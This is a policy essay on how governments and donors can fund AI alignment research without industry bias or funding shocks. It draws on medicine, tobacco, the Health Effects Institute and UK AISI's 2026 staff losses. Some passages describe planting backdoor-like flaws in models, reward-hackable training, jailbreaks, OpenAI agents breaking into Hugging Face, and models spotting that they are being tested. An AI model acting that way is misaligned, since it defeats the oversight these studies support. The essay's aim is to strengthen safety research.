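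The record so far partly supports the government. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. The Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic, also helped pay for research by Baines and colleagues, who found that a popular method of alignment training can fail badly. But The Star reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the published findings are typical.

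### How sponsors affect results in medicine

Nobody has measured the effect of company funding on AI safety research. Medicine has much better evidence, because thousands of trials have tested similar products with and without the manufacturer's money. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on the effects of this funding in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence.

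| What the review compared | Industry-funded studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19–1.37 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70–0.98 |

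If 50 of every 100 independent studies favor a treatment, the first figure implies that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies do too. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

The gap might partly reflect what companies choose to test, since a sensible company pays for large trials of drugs that already look promising. But this cannot easily explain what Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found in trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials paid for by a manufacturer, the reported outcome favored the sponsor's drug, so trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on who paid. A sponsor can get this result without faking data, for example by giving the rival drug at an unhelpful dose.

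Lundh and colleagues also found that the usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference, so peer review may not catch the problem. Safety researchers make similar choices that can each look reasonable to a reviewer, such as which version of a model to test, how hard to try to break it, and which rival to compare it with.

The comparison with medicine is closest when a company pays someone to evaluate its own model or safety method. It is much weaker for a proof in complexity theory, where readers can check every step and no product is being tested. The main risk in theoretical work is that company funding will skew which questions researchers choose to study.

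### The tobacco industry's research council

American cigarette companies showed how a sponsor can influence a field mainly by choosing its questions. In January 1954, after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would pay for research into smoking and health. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

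The council looked independent because a board of respected scientists chose most of the grants and grantees could publish. Many grantees did good work on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, but much of it had little to do with whether cigarettes were making people ill. Meanwhile, the council's existence helped the companies claim that this question was still open. Industry lawyers also chose "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board, some of them intended to produce useful evidence for lawsuits.

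The council could serve the tobacco companies even when its grantees believed that smoking was harmful. Michael Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed scientists with council grants, and more than 90% of the 77 who replied thought that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The council closed after legal settlements in 1998. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public and had used the council to help.

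An alignment fund could fail in a similar way even if every project were sound. For example, it could support 60 good projects on how to make future models safer and none on whether companies' current safety claims are true. A funder therefore needs to check its whole list of projects for gaps as well as each project for bias.

### Does the comparison with tobacco hold?

In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue that large technology companies, like tobacco companies, fund academics to improve their public image, influence universities, affect which questions researchers ask, and find sympathetic experts. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit scientists who would cast doubt on the dangers of secondhand smoke.

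"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the public records of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 technology companies. Among AI researchers whose funding could be traced, 58% had received money from at least one of these companies. Including past jobs and internships raised the share.

These figures show how common the links are, but not how they affect research. Suppose 58 of 100 researchers have company money, and the group publishes 20 papers exposing flaws in companies' models. If about 12 of those papers come from researchers with company money, the funding has made no visible difference. If only four do, the funding might have silenced researchers, or the companies might have avoided funding their critics. The Abdallas did not make this kind of comparison, but the studies in the Cochrane review did.

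The case against the tobacco companies also rests on millions of internal documents released through lawsuits, which show what the companies knew and intended. No similar archive exists for AI. AI companies also have different interests from tobacco companies. Honest research threatened the whole cigarette business because cigarettes could not be made safe, whereas an AI company can profit from making its models more reliable. Several leading AI companies also say openly that AI could be extremely dangerous.

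The comparison is still a useful warning that company funding can affect which questions researchers ask. A company can sincerely want better alignment methods and still not want an outsider to show that its latest model needed another six months of work. The Abdallas' evidence is too weak to justify rejecting all company money, but it is a good reason to keep companies out of project selection.

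### The Health Effects Institute

The best existing model for this comes from air pollution research. In 1977, Congress required vehicle manufacturers to show that new emission control technology would not create unreasonable health risks. The manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust each other's studies. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) as an independent nonprofit, with the EPA and the industry each agreeing to pay about half of its core budget.

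Neither sponsor ran HEI. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired its board for about two decades. The other founding members were Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford University, and William Baker, a former head of Bell Laboratories. They gave HEI a reputation that neither sponsor could easily attack.

HEI divides the scientific work between two committees. The Research Committee plans the programme after hearing from the sponsors and others, runs open competitions and oversees the projects. When a project ends, its final report goes to a separate Review Committee, whose members had no part in choosing or supervising the project. They write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report. UK AISI similarly kept research sponsors off its final panel, but HEI applies this separation to results as well as proposals.

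HEI publishes the results of all the research it funds, regardless of which sponsor they help. Companies and the EPA therefore both know before they pay that they can't suppress an unfavorable result. HEI also takes no position on what the regulations should be.

The Six Cities study was the hardest test of this design. Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after adjusting for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA set strict new limits on fine particles, relying partly on this study and on a larger one that used American Cancer Society data.

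Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The Harvard researchers refused, because they had promised the participants confidentiality. Their critics could then say that expensive regulations depended on secret evidence. To resolve the dispute, HEI chose an outside team, led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa, to examine the data in confidence, and appointed a panel of experts to oversee the work.

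Krewski's team checked samples of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the analysis. They found a programming error that had left out a small part of the follow-up, but correcting it hardly changed the result. They still found a link between fine particles and death after trying other statistical methods and adding explanations that the original researchers had not considered.

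The team's report, published in 2000, supported the main finding with qualifications. The increase in risk was larger among people with less education. In the American Cancer Society data, sulfur dioxide was also linked to deaths, and adjusting for it weakened the apparent effect of fine particles. The report's support was more convincing because the team disclosed these complications.

HEI later published a correction to a study it had funded of daily deaths in 90 American cities. In 2002 the researchers discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the effect of pollution. The estimated rise in deaths for a standard increase in particles fell from 0.41% to about 0.2%. HEI had outside experts review the new analysis and published it, although the correction was awkward for its own programme and the smaller figure was more welcome to industry than to the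 EPA.

The institute's reanalysis did not end the political argument. It appeared three years after the EPA had set the limits, and a House committee subpoenaed the data as late as 2013. But opponents found it much harder to claim that the Harvard researchers had made a simple mistake.

### What would work for AI

The reanalysis may be the most useful part of HEI's record for AI. AI companies often support safety claims with internal records that they cannot publish because the records contain customers' conversations or trade secrets. An independent team could examine the records in confidence, repeat the company's analysis, try alternative analyses and publish its conclusions. The team would need enough time and access to find errors, and the company could request cuts only to protect confidential details.

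HEI's separate committees would also be easy to copy, but reviews would need to be faster than HEI's, since one that takes three years would describe models that nobody uses any more. For most AI projects, a short commentary published within a month would be more useful than a thorough one two years later.

Access is the biggest difference. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, and scientists can sample the air without a manufacturer's permission, but AI companies control the models that researchers study. Even if an AI version of HEI had plenty of money and an excellent board, a company could close the institute's account or withdraw a model halfway through an experiment. The companies would need to promise access in the same contract that commits their money.

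HEI also benefited from a law that gave vehicle makers a reason to want research the EPA would believe. The UK institute has no comparable power over AI companies. If a government required companies to support their safety claims with independent evidence, they would have more reason to pay for it and less reason to leave when they disliked the results.

The two sponsors of HEI also had opposing interests, so each had a reason to watch the other. The British government has less reason to watch AI companies, because it wants them to invest in the country and help modernize public services. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers both the government's plan to exploit AI's opportunities and its preparations for the risks. An AI version of HEI should therefore have some board members chosen by neither the ministry nor the companies, perhaps by a national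 academy.

### Rules for accepting company support

Companies should pay into a common fund, with their contributions fixed for several years and not tied to particular projects. If four companies each gave £5 million a year and the government matched the total, the fund would have £40 million a year and would lose an eighth of its budget if one company left. A separate nonprofit should run the fund, partly because Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise UK AISI against becoming a research funder, which might overstretch its technical staff. Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's grant, so part of this arrangement already exists.

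No company should score proposals or see them before the fund has chosen which to support. Companies know which problems arise in practice, so they should be able to suggest topics, as they do for AI Forge, but their suggestions should be public. Once the fund has chosen, it can ask a company for the access a project needs. If the company refuses, the fund should publish the refusal and let the researcher adapt her plan.

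Credits need their own rules because a company can withdraw them more easily than money it has already paid. The donor should guarantee them for the length of the project, whatever the researcher finds. With each large gift of credits, the fund should also ask for some cash, which researchers could spend on salaries or a rival's models. Cash worth a tenth of OpenAI's £100 million for the Biosecurity Lab, for example, would be £10 million, nearly twice what the company gave the Alignment Project.

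The fund should publish how much each company gave in cash and in credits, which projects used the credits, and any paid positions or shares that its advisers, reviewers and grantees hold in AI companies. Disclosure would let later researchers test whether company support affects findings, which the Abdallas could not do from CVs, though the conflicts of interest would remain.

Limits on moving between jobs should be strictest for people who choose grants or lead tests of a company's models. They should report any job talks with an AI company immediately, stop work that affects it, and wait six months before joining. The institute should pay them during the wait. The Star reports a maximum salary of £145,000 for staff below the senior leaders, so this would cost up to £72,500 per person before pension and taxes. A two-year ban would probably discourage good researchers from joining the institute,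 though in theory it might protect the institute better.

New staff should sell their shares in AI companies, as Hogarth did, and spend their first year on other companies' models. Chairs and board members should not work for an AI company while they hold the post. Clifford's case shows that a promise to stay out of certain decisions may satisfy a government department but not Parliament.

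## Keeping staff and money steady

An institute that keeps AI companies out of its decisions still depends on its government for money and on a few staff for expert judgment. It can lose either within months, while the research it supports takes years.

A British doctorate usually takes three or four years and an American one often takes longer, but UK AISI generally recommended 6 to 24 months for Alignment Project grants. A student who starts a four-year doctorate on an 18-month grant needs two renewals to finish. If each renewal has a 70% chance, she has a 49% chance of getting both. A careful supervisor may suggest a subject with steadier funding, even if nobody cuts the alignment budget.

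Cuts also take much longer to reverse than to make. Suppose a field's funder pays to train ten new researchers a year, then stops for three years. If it later pays for 15 a year, the field needs six years to make up the missing 30.

An institute that sets a research agenda also needs staff who can judge the answers. If the person who wrote UK AISI's problem about harmful actions leaves before an economist solves it, someone else has to work out whether the solution closes the gap in the safety argument. NIST accepted Dual EC partly because it had nobody who could make that kind of judgment.

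### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, added a clause to a defense bill requiring military research to relate directly to a military function. He wanted civilian agencies, especially NSF, to support other research.

The immediate cut was small. The department reportedly found that projects worth less than $10 million failed the test, and Congress loosened the wording a year later. But the clause made officials cautious, and ARPA came under lasting pressure to show that its research had military uses.

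Other funders took over some of the work. In 1972 ARPA handed its 12 university materials laboratories to NSF, whose budget had grown from about $440 million in 1970 to just over $500 million in 1971. Xerox opened its Palo Alto center in 1970, and Robert Taylor could recruit computing researchers who were worried about their ARPA grants. They did excellent work there, but universities lost teachers, and Xerox decided what to do with the results.

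Mansfield had a good case, because if military money can change a whole field as Paul Forman described, a democracy has reason to want civilian funding for its universities. The materials laboratories show that a change of funder doesn't have to end the research, as long as the new funder has the money when the old one stops paying. NSF's increase also had to cover many other subjects, so not every group was as lucky.

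### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. Lighthill was one of the country's most distinguished scientists but did not work on AI. In his 1973 report, he approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but harshly criticized the work meant to connect the two, especially general-purpose robots.

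His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities grows too quickly. A program with ten options at each step has a million sequences to consider after six steps and a trillion after 12. A method that solves a puzzle with a few blocks may therefore be useless in a real factory. This was a fair criticism of many programs of the time, although later ones learned to ignore most of the options.

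The council cut its support, and Britain's leading group, at the University of Edinburgh, suffered most. Its robot Freddy could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, but the project soon ended. Quarrels within the group made things worse, so Lighthill was only partly to blame. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the group's leaders, moved to Sussex in 1974. His student Geoffrey Hinton found little support in Britain for work on neural networks and left for California in 1978. Hinton spent most of his career in North America and shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for this research. But neural networks were also unfashionable among AI researchers, so a more generous council might still have turned him down.

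In 1983, ten years after the Lighthill report, the British government included AI in the Alvey Programme and had to rebuild a field it had allowed to shrink. Lighthill was right that researchers had promised too much, but the Science Research Council could have responded by refusing new robot projects while still funding a few good groups. That would have cost little and left Britain with more experienced people when Alvey began.

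### DARPA's universities, 2001–04

The third shock is a cut in university funding while total spending rises, which is easy to miss in a budget. DARPA told a Senate committee that its spending on computer science rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004. Over the same period, the amount that went to universities fell 43%, from about $214 million to $123 million, and their share fell from 39% to 21%.

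After the September 2001 attacks, more of the work was classified, which ruled out many foreign students and campuses. DARPA also wanted quicker results, and its managers often reviewed projects every 12 to 18 months to decide whether to continue them. Congress had ended one large programme over fears about surveillance, which accounted for some of the fall.

Many researchers turned to NSF, but in 2004 its computing directorate could fund only about one proposal in six. Others accepted shorter projects with more predictable results. A professor who must show progress within 18 months has good reason to avoid questions that need five years, though nobody can list the discoveries this prevented.

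Tony Tether, DARPA's director, replied that the agency existed to serve the military and had no duty to support a particular discipline. He also said that the figures overstated the loss because some computer scientists now worked on DARPA projects that the agency counted under other subjects. University researchers still did well in some of DARPA's applied work. A Stanford team won DARPA's $2 million race for driverless vehicles in 2005, a year after every entrant failed to finish. Tether's defense is reasonable for DARPA, but a field suffers if no other agency takes responsibility for supporting it.

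### What happened in 2026

UK AISI lost several of its alignment experts in 2026. In June its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, founded the nonprofit Resolution (first called Sequent) with colleagues from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. The founders include Jacob Pfau, who had explained how the team turned gaps in safety arguments into research questions. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

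In July, Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base grant and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project took more than six months from opening its call to announcing its awards.

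In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving called coordination "important and under-resourced" and gave the need for it as a reason for working in government. The institute now has to coordinate the field without him. The Alignment Project's website still offers grantees help from UK AISI's alignment team, including a researcher to discuss ideas with throughout a project. Projects that won grants in February could run into 2028, so some grantees may have lost their adviser with most of the work still to do.

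The departures may be partly why a second round in 2026 became unlikely. A second round would have had good proposals to start with. Irving wrote that about 100 of the first applications were very promising, but that the fund was £13–17 million short. New donors then covered much of the gap, but 41 shortlisted proposals still got nothing. Funding all 41 at the average grant size would cost about £18 million.

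Money is not the institute's main problem. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for it in October, almost exactly the size of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The money was part of a package for AI safety and British technology firms, which Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put at more than £700 million.

The Treasury wants the institute to spend its share on testing, research and technical standards, so universities may receive little of it. If the money has to last three years, it comes to £40 million a year. A tenth of that would pay for about nine average Alignment Project grants each year. As with DARPA, academics should track how much of the money reaches them, as well as the total.

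The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Within about four months, two of the people who had built the institute's technical work had moved on or stepped back.

Political support looks strong for now. On 29 November the institute's directors sent the prime minister a warning titled *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham called the institute "a global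 asset". A sudden cut therefore seems unlikely, but neither the quoted warning nor Burnham's praise concerned the institute's staff or grants.

The US center has had more trouble keeping a leader. In April, officials reportedly forced Collin Burns out within a week of his taking the top job because he had worked at Anthropic (a Washington Post report, relayed in Ukrainian by Sizov, 2026, *Trump's New AI "Czar" Has Already Resigned*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A university would be unwise to plan a five-year project around a promise from any of them without a signed agreement.

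### Five ways to make support last

No single arrangement protects both the grants and the people who understand them.

| Arrangement | What it keeps steady | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year endowment | Grant money | Large cost at the start |
| Partner body that holds the money | Grant-making during a government reorganization | The partner may have its own favorites |
| Block grant to a university | Research groups between projects | The university may drift from the subject |
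| Fellowship | A researcher's or student's income | Seldom pays for a team |
| Joint post | The institute's expertise | Divided loyalties |

A permanent endowment needs a lot of capital for the annual income it provides. If £100 million earns 4% a year after inflation, it pays out £4 million annually, or about nine average Alignment Project grants. Spending the capital as well allows much larger annual payments. A fund of *P* that earns a return *r* and runs down over *n* years can pay *Pr*/(1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) each year. Over ten years at the same return, £100 million would provide about £12.3 million annually, enough for 27 grants.

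England set a precedent in 2011, when its education ministry gave the Education Endowment Foundation £125 million to spend over about 15 years on finding out what helps disadvantaged pupils. British spending rules normally discourage departments from paying out money before the recipient needs it, so an alignment endowment would need special approval. It would also need permission to change its research topics, since a ten-year plan for alignment will almost certainly be wrong in places.

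A partner body is easier to arrange, as Canada's agreement with CIFAR shows, but the protection it offers ends when the agreement does. It also needs its own experts. Otherwise it will depend on the institute's staff to judge proposals and will struggle to do so when they leave.

Block grants let a university decide how to spend the money within a broad field. ARPA's early success owed a lot to similar freedom. An institute could give three universities £1 million a year each for five years, or £15 million in total. Each university could then keep a few engineers and junior researchers who would otherwise leave whenever a project ended. The institute would give up some control over topics, so it should choose groups whose judgment it already trusts and check halfway through that they are still working on alignment.

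Fellowships are probably the best value. A four-year British studentship costs roughly £110,000 in living allowance and fees, so 50 would cost £5.5 million, less than 5% of UK AISI's new funding. Fellows should be able to keep the money if they change universities, which Alignment Project grants do not allow. They may leave for a company when they graduate, as many of ARPA's students did, but they would at least have trained in the field.

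JILA, the physics institute that NIST has run with the University of Colorado Boulder since 1962, is a model for the safety institute's own staff. NIST scientists there teach and supervise students alongside the university's professors. Eric Cornell of NIST and Carl Wieman of the university worked together for years on cooling atoms almost to absolute zero, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2001. A similar post in alignment would let a theorist advise the government without giving up a university career. If the safety institute lost its budget, the university would still have someone who knew the agenda. Such staff should not judge proposals from their own departments.

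An institute could also promise that funding cuts will not stop any student from finishing their degree. If 60 students each had two years left, keeping this promise would cost about £3.3 million, which is little enough to set aside in advance. The promise would have softened all three of the earlier shocks.

### Does private money help the institute or replace it?

Resolution plans to study many of the subjects on UK AISI's list, including debate, game theory and learning theory, and to publish openly by default. That could free UK AISI to spend its grants elsewhere. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies say they want to do alignment theory but still aren't doing it, so Resolution is unlikely to duplicate much of their work.

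Resolution also leaves a gap that public money could fill, because it does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders admit that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and reduce opportunities for younger ones. Its grant includes a small budget for outside research, but this will not train a generation of students.

How much this matters depends on how soon extremely capable AI arrives. Irving thinks the field may have only two or three years, though he hopes for ten. If it has two, a doctorate that starts now will finish too late, and the best plan may be to gather experienced people and give them ample computing power. If it has ten, it will be a mistake to put the best supervisors in one nonprofit and train few successors. A private funder can reasonably bet on the short forecast, but a government should also plan for the longer one, because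 universities will find it hard to catch up later.

The stronger worry is that UK AISI will lose its ability to steer research. If Resolution's $160 million lasts three years, it will spend about £40 million a year and offer salaries well above academic ones. Its founders have said they will prepare to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100–150 million if their methods work. UK AISI could not outbid Resolution, and an established theorist would have little reason to follow UK AISI's agenda for a £450,000 grant.

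A small funder can still steer research if it pays for what the large one neglects. An extra £5 million would hardly change Resolution's plans, but it would pay for about 45 doctorates. The money could also support people who think Resolution's approach is mistaken. Resolution's own founders worry that it could settle on too few ideas, as Irving thinks AI companies have.

Private money may also be less steady than it looks. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A donor who holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of their value each year would give $500 million, but only $250 million if the shares lost half their value. The companies might cut their own safety research at the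 same time.

Such donors can still fund work that is awkward for AI companies. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and Redwood was one of two groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan worries that this kind of scrutiny will come to depend on the value of the companies being investigated. A government can reduce the risk by promising to keep its own grants level when private giving falls.

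UK AISI also has early access to companies' models, which Coefficient Giving cannot buy for Resolution. Resolution expects that companies may refuse, or may not be permitted, to share their strongest models with independent groups. UK AISI could test Resolution's methods on models that Resolution cannot see, and tell academics which problems remain. But it will first have to replace the theorists it lost, and Resolution is recruiting from the same small group.

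## Designing a programme for alignment research and testing its effect

Suppose a state AI safety institute has £30 million for academic alignment research over four years and pays its own staff from a separate budget. That sum is slightly more than the total for the Alignment Project's first round and about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. At the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000, it would pay for 66 grants. But a single type of grant would suit some alignment problems badly.

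### Sorting problems by five traits

Five traits of a problem largely determine how to fund it. If companies would pay for the work anyway, a grant adds little. If researchers need access to a model's internals, the institute has to arrange it before awarding any money. If the results could be dangerous, it also has to agree on controls before making the award. How long a result will take determines the length of the grant. If outsiders can easily check the results, the institute can risk funding researchers it doesn't know. Otherwise, it has to fund researchers it already trusts or pay for a better way to check the results.

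| Area | Would companies pay anyway? | Inside access | Hazard of publication | Time to a result | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantees for supervising stronger AI | Rarely | None | Very low | Years, perhaps less with AI | The proofs, but not whether they apply |
| Interpretability | Often | Weights, though public ones may do | Low | One to three years | Only if someone knows the right answer |
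| Science of evaluation | For tests of their products, less for tests of their claims | Sometimes | Moderate, since tests can leak | Months to two years | Yes, if the data are public |
| Resistance to attack | Mostly | Usually only queries | High until someone fixes the weakness | Weeks to months | Yes |
| How alignment training generalizes | Yes, but they may not publish failures | Control of training | Usually low | Six months to two years | On small models |

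These entries are judgments, and a single area can contain very different tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Checking a proof is a crisp task, but deciding what it implies about a real AI system is fuzzy.

### What to pay for, and how

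Research on theoretical guarantees would get £6 million. It would aim to prove, for example, that training by debate makes unsafe behavior rare enough, provided the training is long enough and uses enough data. Theorists have proved guarantees of this kind for some simpler learning algorithms but, as Resolution acknowledges, not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions about the training process and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

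About £3.3 million of this would pay for 30 doctoral students, all starting in the first year, and £2.7 million for 18 grants of £150,000 to established theorists. Some of the grants should go to people who expect to prove that a popular approach cannot work.

Besides Resolution, theory now has RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence in Massachusetts. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to do so. The two could remove the need for public money for theory, but Resolution does not plan to train beginners, so students get more than half of this budget.

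The complaint that the proofs may never apply to real systems is harder to answer. RESI points to cryptography, where researchers stopped patching broken codes and began designing schemes that were secure under explicit assumptions. Those assumptions usually concern a mathematical problem that anyone can try to solve, such as factoring large numbers. But a guarantee about debate also depends on what a trained network will do, which nobody can yet state precisely. RESI argues that definitions and impossibility results can still be useful before a theory is complete, which is a good reason to fund many small pieces of theory instead of one large project.

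Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would get £4 million. Large AI companies already employ people to do it, so the institute should pay for a fair test of rival methods, which the companies are less likely to provide. It could spend £3 million training shared models with hidden flaws and give 20 university groups £50,000 each to look for them. Planting the flaws gives the test a known answer, without which it can be hard to tell a true explanation of a model's behaviour from a persuasive one. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, so that false alarms count against a group.

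A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident, which is the weakness of this plan. The institute could make the contest harder by creating some flaws indirectly, for example by rewarding a model for passing tests that it can cheat on. The institute would then know roughly what had gone wrong but not where to look.

The science of evaluation would get £7 million, split into 14 grants of £500,000. An outside panel would choose the projects through an open call. Companies pay to test their models but have less reason to show that a test is misleading. There are also basic questions about how to combine test results. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three would miss it 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if a shared weakness made them always fail together. Bowkis and colleagues argue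 that misjudging this overlap could make a safety assessment badly wrong even if every individual result is correct.

An institute's own staff could do much of this work, with better access to models than academics have. The grants should therefore fund methods that academics can develop on public models, and the staff should test unreleased models.

Research on resistance to attack would get £3 million, split into 20 short contracts of £150,000 each, which is within the £50,000 to £200,000 range of UK AISI's Challenge Fund. There is little need for long grants, because companies have customers who want secure products and outsiders can quickly tell whether an attack works. The best argument for spending more is that nobody may be responsible for fixing a model once its weights are public. The contracts could focus on those models and on weaknesses that several companies' products share.

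The last area, how alignment training generalizes, would get £7 million for seven teams, with up to £1 million each, including computing. A programme manager should choose the teams, because they will need to change direction when an experiment surprises them. The institute should fund work like that of Baines and colleagues, in which a few altered examples undid a model's good behavior. Findings from small models may not hold for the largest ones, so the institute should ask companies to let grantees repeat the most important experiments on older commercial models.

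These five sums come to £27 million. Of the rest, £2 million would go to open topics and £1 million to measuring what the programme achieves.

### When a safety score mostly measures capability

A grantee can report a higher safety score without having made AI any safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this might happen. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

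Two common alignment tests did poorly because their scores correlated with capability. MT-Bench, in which language models grade a chatbot's answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 0.62. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" scores just by training a larger model.

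The result is less damaging to alignment research than it sounds. Both tests measure which answers people prefer, and people prefer competent answers, so the figures are weak evidence about a test for deception or sabotage. A property that improves with capability can still be important for safety. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation with capability does not make a test good. But they found it hard to predict which tests would follow capability, so they recommend that the designers of every new safety test report its correlation with capability.

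Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later avoided the problem more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They compared each model with itself before and after extra safety training, so differences in model size could not explain the improvement. They also rejected any training method that clearly reduced scores on three capability tests. That check would not catch a method that raised safety scores by making the model generally more capable, so grantees should report capability gains as well as losses.

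An institute could make it a condition of its evaluation grants that teams test the same model with and without their method. Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 80 after a team switches to a newer model and adds its own method. If the newer model scores 77 without the method, the team should attribute only three of the 20 points to the method.

### What changes when AI does the research

Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether AI agents could find the safety training methods themselves. They chose ten problems that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their scores.

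The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems and also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, although the original models had only about two to seven billion weights. On the seven problems for which experienced safety researchers had suggested methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours.

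The agents were also cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, at roughly $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of training the models. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200, at the study's rate of $150 an hour. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between agents and humans was not fair. The humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The agents also had reliable scores to improve, which most alignment problems do not offer.

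Agents did much worse without such scores. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

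The agents' main weakness was judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. A rerun of one project with a different company's model had similar problems. Companies have since released stronger models, so an institute should repeat the experiment before relying on it for a four-year plan.

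Mathematics suits AI because a computer or an expert can check a proof. Resolution cites AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. By November 2026, AI was proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An institute should therefore expect AI to prove many of the theorems on its list, provided someone has stated them well. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions is the hardest part of mathematics, and that today's models probably lack the judgment to do it well.

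Resolution's plan assumes that theory and automation will help each other. People and AI systems would propose a theory, derive a prediction, test it in an experiment and revise the theory. A bad idea would then have to pass both a mathematical and an experimental check. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but accepts that its own proofs will concern simplified systems and still need testing. The plan seems sensible, but the two checks will protect less if the same AI model does both and makes the same mistake twice.

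The paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which two of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, had helped write, explains how such a plan could fail even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. Developers train AI on human approval, so its remaining errors tend to be those that people are least likely to notice. AI also makes mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Resolution cites the paper and says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

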